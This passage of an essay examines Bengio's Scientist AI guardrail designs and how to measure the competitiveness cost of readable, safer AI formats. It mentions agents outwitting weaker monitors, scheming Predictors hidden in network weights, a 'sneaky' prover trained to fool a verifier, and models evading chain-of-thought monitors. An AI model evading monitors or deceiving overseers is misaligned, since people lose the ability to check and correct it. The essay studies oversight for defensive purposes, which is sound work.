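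Bengio and his co-authors claimed that such a system could predict at least as well as a single large network and be much easier to interpret. They had no experiment to support this, and they conceded that methods with a separate world model had done worse when the system had to learn the model than in games with known rules. They also proposed giving the system all existing scientific theories as candidates. This is a mild form of built-in content, because the system could reject any theory that fitted the data badly.

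In the July 2026 design, Bengio and colleagues kept the statements and made the causal structure optional. A statement is any sentence with a definite truth value, such as a claim that it will rain in Montreal on a certain day. It may include mathematics or code. Before training, software rewrites most sentences in the data as records of who said what, so "Hello!", which has no truth value, becomes a statement such as "Yoshua said hello". Only direct measurements, program outputs and proven results count as observed facts.

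A network called the Predictor then learns to estimate the probability that one statement is true given others. It can answer a question directly, or it can use an Explainer, a model that proposes unobserved statements that might help to explain the matter. The Predictor estimates whether these are true and averages over the possibilities:

answer ≈ average of Q(y | x, z) over sampled explanations z,

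where Q is the Predictor's probability, y is the statement in question and x is the context. If the Explainer proposes that the two species of mice compete for food, this can give the same 0.78 chance that A will increase after B's removal as the average over theories did in the 2025 design.

The only firm requirement for the Explainer is that when a source makes a claim, the possible explanations for why the source made it must include that the claim is true. This is meant to stop the Predictor from merely learning what people tend to say. The Explainer may arrange its statements in a chain or a causal graph, but it doesn't have to.

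Programs still appear in the mathematics. Bengio and colleagues define the ideal answer as an average over causal models, each a program that computes every statement from its direct causes. As in 2025, they suggest favouring shorter theories. Nobody could compute this average, so the Predictor only has to approximate its results. The Predictor could output a program, since a statement can contain code, such as the claim that the mouse program describes the island. But a system could meet every requirement without writing a program or drawing a graph.

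The 2026 design also lacks much of the separation between world knowledge and inference that Bengio and Hu wanted. The Explainer suggests what to consider, but the Predictor's weights both contain the knowledge and do the inference. This makes the system more like a language model than the 2025 version was.

### What Bengio expects it to cost

That similarity is the main reason Bengio expects the design to be competitive. In his interview with 80,000 Hours, recorded shortly before the 2026 paper appeared, he said he did not expect the cost to be "really significantly different". Developers could keep using the same kinds of network, raw data and gradient descent, and would change only the training objective and the way they present the data. Other companies' improvements to memory or network design would carry over.

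This is a strong reply to the bitter lesson, because nothing in the format prevents the system from using more computation. The 2026 paper also argues that the format loses no expressive power. You can recover a language model's predictions by asking how likely the document is to continue with each possible next word. In learning theory terms, using statements need not increase the approximation error. But the argument does not establish how much data or computation the Predictor needs to learn these probabilities, and Bengio and colleagues have not tested it.

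Bengio also thinks the Scientist AI might reason better than current models. A language model can write a plausible argument that does not support its answer, whereas the Predictor has to give each step a probability, and training penalises inconsistent probabilities. He adds that the causes of events stay the same when circumstances change, so a system that has learned them should cope better with unfamiliar situations. This second advantage depends on the system learning the causes, which the 2026 design encourages through its training objective but does not enforce by requiring a graph.

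The interviewer, Rob Wiblin, asked why companies were not already investing in the approach if it produced more capable AI. Bengio replied that he had not yet published the mathematics and that competition kept companies focused on small changes to their current methods. That may be true, but companies would also ignore the approach if it did not work.

Wiblin also raised an old worry that a system limited to answering questions will be less capable than one that can act and run experiments. Bengio answered that a good predictor can estimate how much each possible experiment would reveal, and that a separate layer of software could then choose one. The Predictor could learn practical skills, such as using a website, from records of what other agents did and what happened next. It would still need retraining or fine-tuning to update its weights with new results, although Bengio expects it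 to benefit from research on continual learning.

Another doubt concerned subjects outside mathematics and science, the fields that would supply nearly all the verified facts in the training data. Wiblin could imagine the system's standards of evidence "completely falling apart" in psychology. Bengio said that the system would then give probabilities far from 0 and 1, which he regards as honest. But this assumes that the system can tell when it doesn't know enough. Bengio and colleagues list the transfer of factual statements to new subjects among the assumptions that developers still have to test.

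Wiblin estimated that using a Scientist AI to monitor another AI would double the computation, and Bengio called this roughly right. A company that already uses a full-sized language model as a monitor would need little extra computation, because it would replace one large model with another. Bengio suggested that a smaller monitor, which would use less computation, might suffice because it only has to predict harm, but he also warned that an agent could outwit a less intelligent monitor. The 2025 design requires the guardrail to be at least as capable as the system it guards.

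Some of the design's largest disadvantages may have little to do with how the system writes its theories. The mathematical guarantees apply only to a system trained from scratch, which Bengio thinks would cost billions of dollars at full scale. Fine-tuning an existing model is much cheaper but loses the guarantees. The design also rules out reinforcement learning that rewards the Predictor for the effects of its answers on the world, although companies rely heavily on rewards for completed tasks to train their agents. If recorded experience is a poor substitute for such rewards, the system could easily lose more capability from this restriction than from writing explanations as statements.

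Using explanations also takes computation when the system answers a question. If the answers under different explanations typically vary by 0.3 around their average, sampling 100 explanations reduces the sampling error to about 0.03 but requires at least 100 runs of the Predictor. Competing systems also use a lot of computation to reason before they answer, so this need not be a disadvantage. LawZero plans to measure any loss of capability, starting with small models.

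### Proposals that require formal models

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, which Bengio co-authored in 2024, proposes a much more demanding plan. Its proof of safety needs a mathematical world model, a specification of what counts as safe, and a verifier to check the proof. For a power grid, the model might be a set of equations for the voltages, and the specification might be a range within which every voltage must stay. The verifier could not use a sentence such as "the grid will be safe", because a proof needs exact definitions. Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) set up its Safeguarded AI programme to fund work on this approach. Bengio and colleagues thank ARIA, among other funders, in the 2026 paper.

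In the 80,000 Hours interview, Bengio objected that a proof of this kind would need a formula that equals 1 when harm occurs and 0 otherwise. He called that "essentially impossible" for matters involving people and society. For example, nobody has a formula for whether a voter has been manipulated. The Scientist AI would instead receive a description of the harm in ordinary words and allow for several interpretations of it.

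Suppose a guardrail has to decide whether removing all the B mice would harm the island's wildlife. It considers it 90 percent likely that "harm" means a large fall in the total number of animals, which has a 1 percent chance of happening. On the other interpretation, the loss of any species is harm, which is certain to happen. The overall probability of harm is

0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.109.

With a limit of 5 percent, the guardrail would block the removal, even though it looks safe under the more likely interpretation. A formula that encoded only that interpretation would have allowed it. The guardrail will also block some useful actions when harm is described vaguely. It protects people only if the network assigns enough probability to the dangerous interpretation, which Bengio and colleagues assume it will learn to do.

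Bengio's objection applies to the specification of harm rather than to the world model. A developer could use a formal model to predict what an action would do, and a neural network to judge from a description in words whether the result was harmful. Critics could still inspect and run the formal model. This would work best for power grids or chemical plants, where engineers already have good equations. A formal model of voters' behavior would be as hard to write as the definition of harm.

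### What natural language gives up

A scientist AI gives up less competitiveness when it states its theories in natural language, because it doesn't have to find a working program first and can draw on concepts from all the text it has read. It can state a theory about whether someone will be happy in a new job, as Sutton wanted. But sentences have several disadvantages for anyone who wants to check the theory.

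A computer cannot run an explanation written in ordinary sentences. The mouse program predicts 680 mice of species A one year after species B is removed, and anyone can repeat the calculation. The sentence "the two species compete for food" gives no number, so the forecast has to come from the Predictor. A critic can still notice that the explanation omits buried seeds, ask the system about them, and check whether its answers are consistent. If the Predictor directly gives A a 0.95 chance of increasing, but its answers about competition imply 0.78, at least one of those answers is wrong. Agreement would be weaker evidence that the answers are right, because they could all rest on the same mistake.

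Another disadvantage is that a sentence's meaning inside the network depends on training, whereas the rules of a programming language fix what `0.5*B` does. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that the Predictor could be skilled with language and still represent a statement with the wrong meaning. They expect the meaning to settle because the same statement has to help explain measurements, translations and claims from many sources. They propose testing this with paraphrases and contradictions, which could expose many errors but not cover every unfamiliar case.

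Natural language could also weaken the length penalty. The planning routine in the farmer example took 5,000 bits to write as a program, but "Someone is planning to deceive us" takes only six words, or perhaps 60 bits. If the designers measured length in English, the penalty for including a schemer in a theory would be a factor of only 2^60, because the word "planning" stands for a mechanism that never has to be written out. The 2026 paper suggests applying the penalty to complete causal models, which might avoid this problem, but it does not settle on a language. A schemer named in the theory is at least easy for a reader to spot. A schemer that exists only in the Predictor's weights is a greater danger, and a rule about how to write explanations cannot exclude it.

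The safety argument in the 2026 paper accordingly depends much less on people reading theories. It depends mainly on how developers train the Predictor. Because training never rewards the consequences of an answer, Bengio and colleagues argue, it has no reason to favour a Predictor that misleads people to achieve something. They prove that, under their assumptions,

probability of a dangerous Predictor ≤ C × R.

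When randomly initialised networks are grouped by how far their answers are from the ideal ones, R is the largest share of dangerous networks in any group. C is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share.

Bengio and colleagues use a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot to illustrate why R should be small. To let the chatbot seriously harm 100 users, the guardrail might have to wrongly approve 100 messages to each of them. If each error had a 1 percent chance and the errors were independent, the chance of making all 10,000 errors would be 10^(−20,000). The theorem does not assume independence, and real errors could easily have a common cause. If the Predictor misunderstood one kind of psychological harm, it might approve all 10,000 messages for the same reason, and the relevant probability would be that of a single misunderstanding. Bengio and colleagues accept that such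 a systematic misunderstanding would be dangerous, but they expect it to be rare and see no reason for training to favour it. They also say that neither C nor R can be computed directly in practice.

Reviewers could look for such a misunderstanding in a program or causal graph without knowing C or R. Since the 2026 format allows code inside statements, a developer could require a runnable theory wherever a good one exists and accept sentences elsewhere. The developer would then require equations from the guardrail for a chemical plant, but accept explanations in words from the chatbot's guardrail, which has to predict people.

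## Measuring the competitiveness tax

Bengio expects a Scientist AI to cost developers about as much as a comparable language model. Testing this requires first choosing one of three measures of the competitiveness tax. The score lost is how far the safer design scores below the best unrestricted one when both use the same amount of computation. The compute multiplier is how many times as much computation the safer design needs to match the unrestricted design's score. The delay is the number of months since the leading system first reached the safer design's current score.

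The score lost is the easiest to measure, but the same drop in score can increase errors by very different proportions. A fall from 98 to 96 percent doubles the number of errors, while a fall from 50 to 48 percent increases it by only 4 percent. The error rate is therefore a better starting point than the score for converting the loss into an equivalent amount of computation.

### Converting score into computation and time

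Suppose that an unrestricted system's error falls with computation C as

error = F × C^(−γ),

where F is a constant and γ is the scaling exponent. Suppose also that a required format multiplies the error by r at every budget. To match an unrestricted system with budget C, the restricted system needs a budget C′ such that

r × F × C′^(−γ) = F × C^(−γ).

Cancelling F and rearranging gives (C′/C)^γ = r, so

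compute multiplier = C′/C = r^(1/γ).

| Increase in error | Multiplier if γ = 0.3 | Multiplier if γ = 0.15 | Multiplier if γ = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1.07 | 1.14 | 1.5 |
| 10% | 1.4 | 1.9 | 6.7 |
| 50% | 3.9 | 15 | 3,300 |
| 100% | 10 | 100 | 1,000,000 |

When γ is small, error falls so slowly that even a small gap takes a lot of computation to close. In the experiments on colliding objects and molecules, γ ranged from about 0.14 to 0.40.

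By the same formula, a developer who has to use half of a fixed computing budget for something else, such as a second model, ends up with 2^γ times the error, which is 23 percent more if γ is 0.3 but only 3.5 percent more if γ is 0.05. So where extra computation reduces error slowly, a format that raises the error takes a lot of computation to make up for, while a safety measure that only uses computation raises the error very little.

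The formula assumes that enough computation would bring the error down to zero. Ngo and Ravanbakhsh start from a more general law,

error = E + F × C^(−γ),

where E is the error that no amount of computation removes, though they set E to about zero for molecules. In a noisy subject E can be most of the error. Suppose a model of human choices has an error of 1.0, of which 0.8 comes from people's own inconsistency. A format that raises the total to 1.1 has raised the avoidable part from 0.2 to 0.3. The ratio r is then 1.5 instead of 1.1, and with γ = 0.3 the multiplier is 3.9 instead of 1.4. If the format raises E itself, because no theory in that format predicts as well as a network, some scores stay out of reach at any budget.

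A format can also change the exponent, as built-in symmetry seemed to do for molecules. If γ is 0.3 without the format and 0.25 with it, the multiplier grows as C^0.2, or about 1.6 times for each tenfold increase in the budget. A comparison at a single budget would not show this growth.

Expressing the tax in months requires knowing how fast the leading systems improve. Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines many benchmarks into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. In September 2026 it reported that the best score had been rising by about 14 points a year since September 2024. At that pace, a system 7 points below the leader is half a year behind. A compute multiplier also converts into time, given a growth rate for the leaders' effective computation, which counts better methods as well as more chips. If this grew tenfold a year, for example, a multiplier of 1.4 would mean a delay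 of less than two months, and a multiplier of 6.7 a delay of about ten months.

Competing companies probably care most about the gap in months, but that figure depends on the pace of progress. If the best score rose by 28 points a year, a 7-point gap would be a delay of only three months, although the difference in ability would be the same. A general index may also include skills that a guardrail does not need.

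### The parts of the tax

The 2026 design for the Scientist AI has three stages: preparing the data, predicting, and deciding whether to release the prediction. Each stage has its own overhead, and requiring theories to be written as programs or causal graphs would add more.

| Part | Where the cost comes from | What could reduce it |
|---|---|---|
| Preparing data | Rewriting text as records of who said what | Smaller rewriting models, reuse of the data |
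| Searching for theories | Writing, fitting and rejecting candidates | Better proposals from language models |
| Lost expressiveness | No theory in the format predicts as well as a network | A richer format |
| Running theories | Simulating programs, averaging over explanations | Amortized inference |
| Checking theories | Proofs, tests and reviewers' time | Shorter theories, automatic checks |
| A second model | Monitoring another AI instead of replacing it | A smaller monitor |

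Bengio and colleagues describe what the prepared data must look like but give no algorithm for producing them, so we can only guess how much computation this stage needs. A simple network uses about two operations per weight to process a token and about six to train on it. A rewriting model has to read every token and write roughly as many, which takes about four operations per weight. Rewriting therefore adds about 7 percent to the training computation if the rewriting model has a tenth as many weights as the model being trained, and about two thirds if the models are the same size. A developer only has to rewrite the data once and can use them for several training runs.

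The overhead of checking varies more. Using Lean added about a fifth to the time OpenAI spent on its Navier–Stokes proof, but no proof checker exists for a theory about mice, so people would have to do some of the checking. The overhead of a second model is easier to estimate, and Wiblin and Bengio estimate that it would roughly double the resources needed.

Some of these extra computing requirements multiply and others add. Suppose the format raises the error by 10 percent and γ is 0.3, so the Scientist AI needs 1.4 times the usual training computation, and preparing the data adds 0.07 times the usual amount. The total is about 1.5 times the usual amount if the Scientist AI replaces an ordinary model, and about 2.5 times if it monitors one that the company trains anyway.

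### The legibility tax

Researchers have measured several related tradeoffs, starting with the one between a language model's accuracy and how easy its solutions are to check. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) at OpenAI trained models from the GPT-4 family on grade-school mathematics problems. When they rewarded a model only for correct answers, it became accurate, but its solutions grew longer and eventually became largely unintelligible. Contractors given 45 seconds to judge each solution made more mistakes and took longer than with the model's original solutions.

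The team then trained the model, which they called the prover, together with a much smaller verifier. In each round, the verifier learned to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones. The prover was rewarded in a "helpful" role for correct solutions that convinced the verifier, and in a "sneaky" role for incorrect solutions that convinced it. After several rounds, contractors could judge the helpful solutions about as well as the original ones. The prover was more accurate than it had been at the start, but less accurate than the version trained only for correctness. Kirchner and colleagues called this shortfall a legibility tax. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, put accuracy at 60 percent for the legible prover and 80 percent for the version trained only for correctness, so the legible prover made twice as many errors.

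Training worked when the verifier had between a thousandth and about a sixtieth of the prover's computation. With a ten-thousandth, training became unstable and the prover was weak. With a verifier as large as the prover, the prover did well but its solutions were hard to read. A checker can therefore run on far less computation than the prover, but if it is too weak it may be unable to check at all.

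Kim and Lee avoided most of the loss by first training a solver only for correctness, then training a separate translator to rewrite each solution in a checkable form while keeping the solver's answer. With Llama 2, an older open model with 7 billion weights, the solver got 57.0 percent of problems right and the translator 56.9 percent. Their version of the original method, which trained one model to be both correct and convincing, got 22.3 percent. They suggest that part of that model's loss came from having no chance to reason before writing the solution. They did not test whether people found the translations easier to check.

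Translation also weakens the link between an explanation and an answer. The solver produces the answer before the translator writes anything, so if the answer is wrong, a faithful translator has to write a justification for it. In mathematics, a good verifier can reject that justification, but an explanation of a forecast about the mice could still leave out the factors that determined the forecast.

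### Answers in a fixed format

In *The Format Tax*, Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026) tested a milder requirement, that a model answer in a set format. They asked ten language models to answer either freely or in one of four formats, including JSON, which puts information into labelled fields that software can read. On mathematics, science and logic problems, the six models with public weights lost between 0.9 and 6.6 percentage points of accuracy on average when the prompt asked for a format. Three of the four commercial models gained 1 to 3 points. For the models that lost accuracy, most of the loss came from asking for a format in the prompt, and adding software that blocked invalid output generally reduced accuracy less. Letting a model reason freely first and format its answer afterwards recovered most of the loss.

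*Capacity, Not Format* (Fan, 2026) used harder problems and a longer form, with fields for the known values, the approach, each step and its verification. To separate the effect of the format from the effect of the extra writing, Fan also asked the models for the same analysis in ordinary prose. The table gives the percentage of difficult competition problems each model solved.

| Model | Free reasoning | Same analysis in prose | JSON form |
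|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 89.3 | 89.0 | 88.7 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 88.7 | 80.7 | 52.5 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 62.3 | 53.7 | 34.3 |

Sonnet and Haiku were equally good when they could reason freely, but only Haiku lost accuracy with the form. Much of Haiku's loss came from reaching the answer length limit before it had finished. GPT-4o-mini still lost 28 points with a limit four times as long. Lee and colleagues found no loss for the same version of Haiku, probably because their problems were easier on average and their formats demanded less.

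Fan argues that strong models look immune only because most tests are too easy for them. On problems from a harder mathematics competition, Claude Opus 4.7's accuracy fell from 96.2 to 91.0 percent with the JSON form. Its errors rose from 5 to 12 out of 133 problems, but a difference of seven is weak evidence. If Fan is right, a developer should measure the tax on problems that the best current model can only just solve, since companies compete on those.

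A form like this tests the effect of the output format, because the final answer need not follow from the other fields. Requiring a correct program or causal graph could reduce performance far more. It could also improve performance, as in Murphy's experiments, where a language model predicted better by writing theories than by answering directly.

### Networks with readable insides

The largest measured competitiveness tax comes from making the network itself readable. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, 2025) describes small transformers trained at OpenAI on Python code with most of their weights forced to zero. In the sparsest networks, only about one weight in a thousand was nonzero, so each neuron had few connections. For each of 20 simple tasks, such as choosing the right quotation mark to close a piece of text, the team removed every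 part of the network that the task did not need. The remaining circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in an ordinary network with the same overall error. The quotation-mark circuit had 12 nodes and 9 connections.

These circuits helped the researchers predict mistakes. One circuit estimated how deeply brackets were nested by averaging over all the preceding text, so the researchers expected it to get the depth wrong after a very long list, and it did. But a researcher needed about a day to interpret each of the three circuits they studied closely, even though they had chosen circuits that looked simple.

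Sparse networks needed 100 to 1,000 times more computation to train and run than ordinary networks of comparable ability. Given equal computation, their error would be 26 to 41 percent higher than that of ordinary networks if γ were 0.05, and four to eight times as high if γ were 0.3. If effective computation grew tenfold a year, sparse networks would be two to three years behind ordinary ones. Gao and colleagues expect better software and training to reduce the extra computation, but think sparse networks are unlikely ever to be as efficient as ordinary ones.

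The figure also depends on which operations are counted. *When Data Is Scarce* (2026) explains that researchers can count only the operations on nonzero weights, or all the operations of an ordinary network of the same size. The higher count is closer to the number of operations current software performs, because the software cannot fully exploit the zeros. For a network with one nonzero weight in a thousand, the two counts differ by a factor of a thousand.

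Later work has added to the benefit of sparse training more than it has reduced the drawbacks. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights can be explained individually, far more than in ordinary networks. But the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (November 2026) reports that sparse training still takes substantially more computation and that it remains hard to keep networks readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights.

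The competitiveness tax therefore depends heavily on what has to be readable. It was almost zero when a translator explained an answer that the solver had already chosen, and a factor of 100 or more when the researchers wanted to follow the network's own calculations. A scientist AI with explicit theories would need a level of readability between these two, because its network could find a theory by any means, but the answer would have to come from the theory.

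### LawZero's planned comparisons

In his 80,000 Hours interview, Bengio described two ways LawZero intends to measure how its design affects honesty and capability. One is to train a model with fewer than 10 billion weights from scratch, using the Scientist AI's training objective and prepared data, and compare it with an open model of the same size trained on the same raw data. Neither model would be competitive with the leading systems, but the difference between them would be informative. The other is to take a larger existing model, preferably one that has not yet gone through reinforcement learning, and train it further with the new objective. Tracking honesty and capability during this fine-tuning would show how much of one the developer gives up for the other.

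Bengio warned that the second comparison is difficult to interpret. LawZero had already found that most open models get lower benchmark scores after a little fine-tuning on any data. He suspects that their developers fitted them too closely to the benchmarks. Suppose a model's score fell from 70 to 64 after fine-tuning with the Scientist AI objective, and an identical copy's score fell to 65 after the same amount of fine-tuning on ordinary text. Only 1 of the 6 lost points would be due to the objective. LawZero could include such a copy as a control and use new questions that no developer has trained on.

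The comparison from scratch avoids this problem but has others. It could overstate the tax, because the open model's developers may have spent many training runs improving their methods, while LawZero's objective is new. A test at one small size could understate the tax if the gap grows with computation. Estimating the exponent would require tests at several sizes.

These comparisons would measure the loss in competitiveness from using a Scientist AI that explains itself in sentences, but not the further loss from requiring programs or causal graphs, since the 2026 design requires neither.

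### An experiment with programs and graphs

A more direct experiment would give several copies of one base model the same budget and vary only what each copy has to submit.

| Group | What the model submits | What produces the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Free | A probability or a number | The model, by any method |
| Statements | Statements in ordinary language, with probabilities | A fresh copy of the model that sees only the statements and the question |
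| Program or graph | A program, or a causal graph with a rule for each variable | A computer that runs it |

All the groups should be able to reason freely before they write their submission, because the format experiments suggest that reasoning and writing in the required format at the same time avoidably lowers performance. Each group should also receive the same amount of training in its own format. Otherwise the experiment would partly measure how unfamiliar the format is. A fourth group, like Fan's control, could write as much explanatory prose as the statements group but answer by any method.

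The compute budget has to cover everything, including rejected theories, fitting, simulations and checks. Researchers should report it both in operations and in hours on identical chips, since the two can differ greatly. They should also repeat the experiment at several budgets. Suppose the free group reaches an error of 20 percent with a budget of 1, and the program group needs a budget of 4. The multiplier is then 4. If the free group reaches 15 percent with a budget of 4 and the program group needs 64, the multiplier has grown to 16.

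The questions should cover several domains, such as mechanics, cell biology, laboratory choices and ordinary social life, with a separate result for each, because an average could hide a large tax in one of them. In the risky-choice experiments, even expected utility theory was only 3.4 points less accurate than an unconstrained network, but that is little evidence of how large the tax would be when predicting a news report. Within each domain, half of the questions could concern ordinary conditions and half interventions absent from the data, such as removing species B. An explicit theory might lose on ordinary conditions but win on interventions, which a guardrail mainly depends on.

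Detecting a small difference in accuracy takes many questions. Suppose two groups disagree about the right answer on 10 percent of the questions, and their true difference in accuracy is 2 points. A test would need about 2,000 questions per domain to have an 80 percent chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5 percent significance level.

The researchers would also have to check that the theory really determines the answer. A program can contain the line "return 680" after its author has worked out the answer some other way. One remedy is to collect the theory before revealing the questions and then use it for all of them. This is stricter than the 2026 Scientist AI design, in which the Explainer proposes statements for a particular question. If the statements group writes a new explanation each time, a second model can try to reproduce its answers from the explanations alone. If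 it agrees with 90 percent of the answers when it sees the explanations and 70 percent when it sees only the questions, then the explanations have supplied

(0.90 − 0.70) / (1 − 0.70) = 0.67,

or two thirds of what was missing. This resembles a measure called coverage. Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, have a language model grade whether a written chain of reasoning contains everything a person would need to reach the same answer, and whether a person could follow it. They caution that such grades do not replace tests against models that deliberately try to evade a monitor.

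Editing the theory is a stronger test. If someone changes the dietary overlap in the mouse program from 0.5 to 0, its forecast for an island with 600 mice of each species should rise from 600 to 680 A mice. The statements group's forecast should also rise when someone replaces "the two species compete for food" with "the two species do not affect each other". If it stays the same, the group probably didn't derive it from the statements.

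If the program group does worse than the free group, researchers can find out why by giving the program group the best theory any person or system has found. If its error then matches the free group's, the tax comes from search, and better language models may reduce it. If a gap remains after long searches by several systems, the format probably excludes something the network can represent.

Finally, reviewers could look for faults the researchers have planted, such as a program that ignores buried seeds or a statement that reverses cause and effect. As in the OpenAI experiment, the reviewers would work under a time limit, and the researchers would count the faults reviewers find in each group's submissions. A developer could then compare the extra computation with the number of additional faults it allows reviewers to catch.
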